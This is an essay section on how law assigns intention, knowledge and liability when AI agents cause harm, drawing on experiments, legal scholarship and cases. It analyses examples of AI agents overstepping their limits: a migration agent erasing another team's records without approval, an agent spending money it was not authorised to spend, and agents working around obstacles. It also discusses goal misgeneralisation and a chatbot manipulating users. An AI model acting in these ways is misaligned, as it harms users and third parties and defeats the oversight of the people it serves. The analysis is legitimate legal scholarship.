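Evidence about software agents without bodies mostly concerns harm that the agent uses as a means. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. The hacking is a means, as in the used variant of the migration case. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking, with just over 50 people in each group. The table gives average ratings out of 100, with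 the AI system first and the user second.

| Who made the choices | Caused the losses | Deserved blame | Could foresee the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 and 82 | 47 and 87 | 52 and 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 and 51 | 74 and 50 | 69 and 42 |
| AI chose both | 78 and 48 | 73 and 49 | 69 and 41 |

People rated the system's foresight at 52 when the user told it to hack the accounts and at 69 when it thought of the hacking itself, even though it had at least as much warning of the losses when it was following orders. They may have regarded a system that follows orders as a mere tool that foresees nothing. Or they may have decided who was responsible and adjusted their foresight ratings to match. Either way, jurors who hear that an agent chose its own plan may be more likely to believe that it foresaw the result.

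Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI system had done. People consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both took the same action. In another experiment, adding the system's developer to the story lowered the ratings of the user as a cause but not those of the AI system. This is some evidence against the idea that people play down a machine's part whenever they can hold a human responsible.

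### Is the everyday concept the legal one?

All these experiments measure what people attribute to machines, and people can attribute states that a machine does not have. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make people perceive it as more intentional, although the researchers hold that such robots have no intentions. Even on an interpretationist view, which ties aims to successful prediction, a machine does not have an aim just because most people attribute one to it.

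Someone who thinks the law should use the everyday concept of intention can accept this and still find the experiments important. When a judge leaves "intention" to the jury, the word may have no technical meaning for them to miss. The law then relies on the jurors' own concept, so evidence about how people use the word is evidence about what the law requires. Carro and Lagnado make a similar point about causation, since legal decisions about it often rest on common sense. If ordinary speakers apply the concept of intention to robots as readily as to people, a philosopher who insists that only conscious beings can intend anything may be proposing a change in the law.

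This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace the jurors' concept with a philosophical theory. But the concept settles only what jurors should look for, and they still have to decide whether it was there. In the fertiliser experiment, the researchers stipulated what the robot knew. In a trial over the migration case, someone would have to prove that the agent had forecast the erasure. If it hadn't, jurors who decided that it foresaw the erasure would be wrong about the facts, however well they understood the concept.

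It is also unclear which features of people's answers belong to the concept of intention and which are mistakes in applying it. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on whether side-effects are intentional, though he thought it could give useful guidance. Few people would defend a rule under which the same choice was intentional in an android and unintentional in a less lifelike robot. The influence of moral judgement is harder to dismiss. If it is a mistake, jurors are letting their disapproval distort a finding about someone's state of mind. If Knobe is right that it is part of the concept, they are using the word correctly, but their finding of intention is not an independent reason for blame. A judge could tell jurors to ignore what a robot looks like, but telling them to ignore how bad the harm was would then give them a different concept from the one they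 brought to court.

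## Whose mental state counts when an AI system causes harm?

An AI system is property under current law, so the team that lost its records in the migration case cannot sue the agent, and a prosecutor cannot charge it. They have to find a person or a company, such as the developer that trained the agent, the business that used it, or the engineer who told it to move the database. Perhaps none of them thought about the other team's records. If the claim or offence requires knowledge, the only forecast of the loss may then be inside the agent, which cannot be a defendant.

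Legal scholars have suggested that a court could judge the people involved by whether they acted reasonably, treat the AI agent's conduct as their own, use the agent's goals and forecasts as evidence against them, or hold the agent itself liable.

### Judging people by what is reasonable

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, a business could avoid liability by giving an employee's work to a program. To prevent this, they propose two methods that courts already apply to people whose thoughts are hard to discover and to companies, which have no thoughts of their own. A court can ascribe an intention to a defendant regardless of what the defendant actually intended, or hold the defendant to an external standard such as reasonable care.

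The law would therefore presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The people who design, maintain and use a program would be liable if they acted unreasonably, even where a human who did the same thing without a program would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Using a program would not lower the standard where the law already demands more than reasonable conduct, as it does of someone who manages another person's money.

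Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers human defendants' actual thoughts mainly in order to protect their liberty. In Counterman v. Colorado, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had understood that he was frightening others. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of being mistakenly prosecuted. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking by fear.

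One of their examples is a language model that invents crimes when someone asks it to list a man's offences. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such answers. The person who wrote the prompt does have intentions. If she set out to get damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, they would treat her as having the "actual malice" that American defamation law requires.

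In the migration case, a court could ascribe an intention to erase the records in all three variants, because the erasure was foreseeable in each. It would then ask whether a reasonable business would have let the agent delete other teams' files without a backup or anyone's approval. The court could answer this without finding out what the agent had forecast.

The best objection to the argument from liberty is that humans have liberty to lose, and Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that humans must answer for what AI programs do. This matters less when the penalty is damages, which people already have to pay for carelessness. But for a serious crime, a court applying the rule would convict a developer of an offence that requires purpose when the prosecution had proved only that she was unreasonable.

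Their presumption also goes further than the authority they cite for it, the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The Restatement treats a person as having desired a result if he *knew* it was certain or substantially certain, which is the Identity view applied to civil claims. Their presumption covers everything foreseeable, so it is closer to the rule in Smith, which Parliament reversed.

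### Treating the system's conduct as someone else's

Gervais and Nay also want humans to bear responsibility, but they think a court can call an AI system's conduct intentional without deciding whether the system has a mind. They regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts often use it without examining anyone's thoughts. In the American case of Lucy v. Zehmer, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, either by combining what several employees knew or by imputing one employee's mental state to the company.

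The proposed factors are how far the system chose its own methods, whether it persisted with a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. If the conduct counts as intentional for some legal purpose, the consequences fall on the people or companies behind the system.

In a civil claim, the business in the migration case would be liable for the agent's actions much as it would be for those of a technician who erased the records while doing his job, even though no manager had foreseen the erasure. In a criminal trial, Gervais and Nay would ask whether someone was reckless in releasing or using the agent, rather than attribute the agent's mental state to a manager. A developer that knows its agents persistently find ways around obstacles will have trouble calling the result an accident, and one that declines to test its agents may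 be wilfully blind.

Critics might say that this in effect makes the AI system a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that a court can attribute conduct for one area of law without doing so for another, and that attribution doesn't give the system a right to own property or to sue. The human principal also remains responsible.

Their use of opacity is a more serious problem. If nobody can explain why the agent erased the records, that may be a good reason to make the business prove it was careful, or to hold it liable without proof of fault, but it is not evidence that anyone intended the erasure. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not establish intent as a mental state. But then calling the erasure "intentional" adds little to the conclusion that the business should pay.

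Attribution also requires someone to attribute the conduct to. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's observation that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These officeholders can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. An AI agent can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human responsible for it.

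Even when everyone involved is known, they may disagree about whose agent the AI system was. An employer is not usually liable for harm an employee causes after abandoning his work to pursue something of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that drift from their tasks without checking with the user, and combines it with strict liability for the product. The messages between the user and the agent would show where the agent departed from its task.

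In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to seek access but not to spend that money.

The used variant of the migration case is hard to classify this way. The deletion helped complete the task, so the agent looks more like an overzealous employee than one on a frolic. But the agent never asked the user to approve the deletion, and Yao treats such unapproved steps as a sign of drift. The case for drift would have been much stronger if the agent had also deleted the other team's backup. A California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

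### Using the system's goals and forecasts as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating an AI system as if it had agency, but only to trace what it did back to human choices. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction and contrast it with corporate personhood, which can shield the people behind a company. They use a feature of the system as a proxy for each element of fault.

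| Element of fault | Proxy in the system | Evidence a court could examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Goal-directedness | The reward or the examples used in training |
| Foresight | Predictive processing | Risk scores and logged warnings |
| Breach of a standard of care | Safety architecture | Safeguards that the designers included or left out |

If a developer rewards a system for getting around copyright protections, the reward is evidence that the developer intended infringement. If the developer rewards the system for maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences, and the system produces harmful material, the reward may be evidence only of recklessness or negligence. On foresight, Mukherjee and Chang compare the developer to a drug company, which cannot call a side-effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it.

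This suits the migration case well. If the agent logged a 99% chance of erasure before it ran the command, the log is evidence of what its developer could have found out. It is also evidence of a design flaw, because the developer built an agent that could predict erasure and still run the command. A court could draw both conclusions without deciding whether the agent knew anything.

But the log shows only what people could have known. If the agent made its forecast a second before it deleted the files, no human was aware of the forecast in time, and knowledge under the Model Penal Code requires awareness. Mukherjee and Chang call what the log establishes "constructive knowledge", which is a good basis for finding negligence but not for convicting someone of an offence that requires actual knowledge.

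Mukherjee and Chang also count a model's "embedded knowledge", meaning what it learned from its training data. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably processed descriptions of most kinds of harm, so counting this knowledge could make almost any harm foreseeable. They leave the limits to the courts.

The proxy for intent is the weakest, because a learned system's goal can differ from the reward its developer chose. In the used variant, erasing the records was the agent's own aim, which is no evidence that the developer shared it. The proposal could also encourage developers to keep fewer logs, since logs might be used against them. A court could discourage this by drawing an adverse inference against a defendant who controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour, as Gervais and Nay suggest.

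### Holding the system itself liable

In 2015, Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an artwork in the form of a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for display in a gallery. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the story to introduce a harder case. They imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms, gradually learns to shop on more websites, and ends up buying Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a Hard AI Crime, because the conduct would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability.

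The obvious objection to convicting the program is that it lacks the guilty mind the prosecution must prove. Abbott and Sarch consider imputing a developer's or user's mental state to the program, as courts impute an employee's to a company. This does not help with a Hard AI Crime, because no developer or user has a culpable mental state to impute.

Abbott and Sarch also consider creating offences for AI systems that require no mental element. Duff argues that such offences unjustly brand innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch think this objection is weaker for an AI system, which they assume has no feelings or interests. Their remaining option is to define mental states that an AI system itself could have.

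The legal scholars Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor also discuss Random Darknet Shopper. They ask separately whether an AI system can perform the prohibited act, can have the corresponding mental state, and has the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility. On the Identity view, the migration agent might meet the first two conditions if its aim and forecast are real. It could still fail the third if it cannot understand why destroying other people's work is wrong.

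Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known defender of punishing AI systems, sees no reason to withhold criminal liability from an entity that satisfies every element of an offence. But satisfying the elements only makes an entity eligible for punishment, and punishing it still needs a justification. Abbott and Sarch find two possible benefits: developers might take more care if they stood to lose the system, and a conviction might show victims that their losses were taken seriously. They weigh these benefits against the harm to innocent owners and users, confusion about what guilt means, and pressure to give AI systems rights. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

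The migration case supports their conclusion. The agent may no longer exist, and shutting down the underlying model would punish every other customer who relied on it. The developer can correct the model without a conviction. The other team needs its records back, or compensation, and the agent can provide neither.

### Legal duties without legal personhood

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that AI agents should have legal duties but no rights, and that developers should have to build agents that obey those duties. It warns against "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would harm the user's interests too much. A drug smuggler behaves like this when he keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched.

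The proposal is aimed especially at government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. An official who cannot be sued has less reason to stop an AI agent from breaking the law. Under the proposal, agents would not have to follow every law perfectly and could sometimes take actions that might turn out to be illegal.

A forecast would then matter before the agent acted as well as in court afterwards. If the migration agent had a duty not to destroy other people's data without permission, a 99% chance of erasure would be a reason to take the slow plan or contact the owners, while with a 1% chance it might reasonably go ahead. The Identity view is convenient here because the agent can check its forecast without working out its own purposes.

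However, a duty protects the records only if the agent recognises that it applies. If the agent erases the records anyway, someone still has to compensate the other team. *Law-Following AI* therefore presents the duties as a complement to liability for developers and users, particularly where liability alone is a weak safeguard.

### Harm that is rare in each use but certain overall

Developers often know how frequently their systems fail, even if they cannot predict a particular failure. Suppose a developer's agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of erasing a customer's records each time it moves a database, and customers use it for 2 million moves a year. The developer should expect about 20 losses a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without any loss is 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The developer can then be almost certain that some customers will lose records,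 although any one customer is very unlikely to.

Kenneth Simons, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2012 article that this "statistical knowledge" should not normally count as knowledge of a particular harm. It is usually seriously wrong to do something knowing that it will injure a particular person, but it may not be wrong at all to carry on a large activity knowing only that it will eventually injure somebody. A builder of skyscrapers, for example, can be almost sure that some workers will be hurt, however careful the firm is. If each risk is small and justified, adding the risks together does not make them a serious wrong. A later version of the American Law Institute's Restatement similarly suggests limiting "substantial certainty" to cases where the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group.

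Comparing the developer with a much smaller and more careless rival shows the strength of this argument.

| | Large developer | Small rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a loss in each migration | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Migrations per year | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| Expected losses per year | 20 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one loss | Almost 100% | 39% |

Suppose a large developer's agent is a hundred times safer than a small developer's, but has so many more customers that only the large developer is virtually certain that somebody will lose records. If the law treated this statistical knowledge as knowledge, a company could become guilty of a more serious offence just by attracting more customers.

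One reply is that a person can know he will cause harm without knowing who the victim will be. Someone who poisons one bottle in a shop that sells a thousand knows that a customer will probably die, although each customer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of buying that bottle. The fact that his knowledge is statistical would not excuse him. Someone who releases the agent likewise makes a single decision, and can know that it will probably lead to harm even if any one use is unlikely to.

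Simons could answer that the poisoner does something unjustifiable, whereas releasing a useful agent may be justified. That is true, but then the important difference is justification, not the kind of knowledge. Suppose the developer's engineers find a check that would prevent 19 of the 20 losses and add one second to each migration, or about 23 days of computer time a year in total. A manager who refuses to add the check can no longer say that the losses are an unavoidable result of releasing a useful product. She knows the risk and has no good reason for taking it, so a court could call her reckless without deciding whether she also has "knowledge".

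The distinction also becomes less clear if the agent can predict which migrations will go wrong. Suppose it forecasts a 99% chance of erasure before each of the 20 losses and almost no chance before the other migrations. The developer could easily make the agent stop whenever its forecast exceeds 50%. A developer that knows this and leaves the agent unchanged has decided, in effect, that the agent should carry on even when it is almost certain to destroy someone's work. This is like rigging a gun to fire at whoever opens a door, where the owner may not know who will open it or when, but knows what will happen to that person.

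No human in this example knows in advance that a particular team will lose its records, so Simons's objection to saying that the developer knows of a particular harm still applies. But the losses are no longer scattered accidents that nobody could have identified in time.

### When programs trade with each other

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when two parties' programs made a contract. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. A fault at Quoine cut off outside price data, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2's program fell back on prices that its programmer had set for such a situation, and sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

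Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority of the judges looked at what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had set the fallback prices to protect the firm, and the judges did not find that he had been trying to exploit a mistake he knew buyers would make, so the defence of mistake failed. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades.

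The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input. A trained network can be deterministic too, but nobody writes the rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. In the migration case, no programmer chose the fast plan, so a court would have no programmer's reasons for that choice to examine. Under the majority's approach, the court would look instead to the engineers who trained the agent and the user who instructed it, and they may have had no belief about the records. Lord Mance's question would be easier to adapt, since a reasonable technician who saw the 99% forecast would have stopped. But using it would move the law towards the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin support.

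In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission considered how AI systems might create gaps in liability, including where the law requires a mental element. It raised the possibility of giving some systems legal personality but did not propose any reforms.

### Computer misuse

Some offences already require less than intention. Under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. Causing someone or something else to do the act also counts.

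An engineer who tells an AI agent to destroy a rival team's records is guilty under ordinary principles, because the law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a child, as if he had committed it himself. The migration case is harder because the engineer wanted only to move a database. Even if he was reckless about damaging data, the prosecution would have to prove that he *knew* the act was unauthorised. The AI agent may have had information that the files belonged to another team while the engineer had none, in which case each would meet only part of what the offence requires.

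American courts sometimes combine the knowledge of several employees, a method developed to convict companies. A court could similarly combine an AI agent's information with an engineer's recklessness, but using this method against an individual engineer would hold him responsible for knowledge he never had.

### Manipulation by objective or effect

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by covering effects as well as objectives. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble states that the provider or user need not have intended the harm.

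Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it learns to do so by making lonely users feel worse about their friends. The company may not have wanted this, but regulators need not prove that it did, because the article includes the words "or the effect". If the technique was neither subliminal nor deceptive, regulators may still have to show that it was "purposefully" manipulative, and the article leaves unclear whose purpose counts.

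Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act will still miss many harms from chatbots, especially therapy chatbots. A chatbot may reinforce a user's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help, because some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust. This kind of harm resembles harm that a developer foresees statistically, since no single conversation need be likely to cause it.

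American courts have approached a similar problem through the law on defective products. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the plaintiff sued over the death of a user who took his own life after conversations with a chatbot. Gervais and Nay report that in 2025 the court allowed the claims to proceed without deciding whether the chatbot had intended anything. It asked whether the company should have foreseen that users could become emotionally dependent, and whether its design choices had created an unreasonable risk. The ruling came before any trial of the facts.

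### Autonomous weapons

International criminal law is stricter about the mental element. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Law Commission used almost the same words in its 1993 definition of intention. In the Bemba case in 2009, the court's judges read Article 30 as requiring near-certainty and held that *dolus eventualis* was not enough.

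*Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) explains that, after enough learning, a system's behaviour can become effectively independent of what its designers programmed. Its behaviour is also harder to predict on a battlefield than in chess, where the system can see the whole board and the players take turns. A commander may therefore be unable to foresee what a weapon that learns will do, and an investigator may be unable to explain afterwards why it did it.

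Most discussion of autonomous weapons concerns accidents, but Greipl considers people who deliberately use them to commit crimes. A commander who sends out a weapon to kill prisoners means to cause their deaths. The weapon's unpredictability should then matter much less than it would if the deaths were a side-effect, because a person can directly intend a result that he thinks unlikely.

Suppose a commander wants to capture a series of enemy positions and knows that, in each attack, the weapon has a 5% chance of killing soldiers who are trying to surrender. He is not aware that this will happen in any particular attack. But if the risks are independent, it is about 99.4% likely to happen at least once in 100 attacks, so he may have the mental element if the judges consider the campaign as a whole.

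Simons's argument supports considering the attacks separately, but it is less persuasive here than for a builder or a software company. Workers and customers usually benefit from the activity that endangers them and can often refuse to take part, whereas the surrendering soldiers gain nothing from the weapon and cannot avoid it. A commander who continues after the first few killings also has better evidence of what the weapon does, so his later decisions are harder to excuse than his first. But the Article 30 test depends on what he was aware of, which gives him a reason not to investigate those killings.
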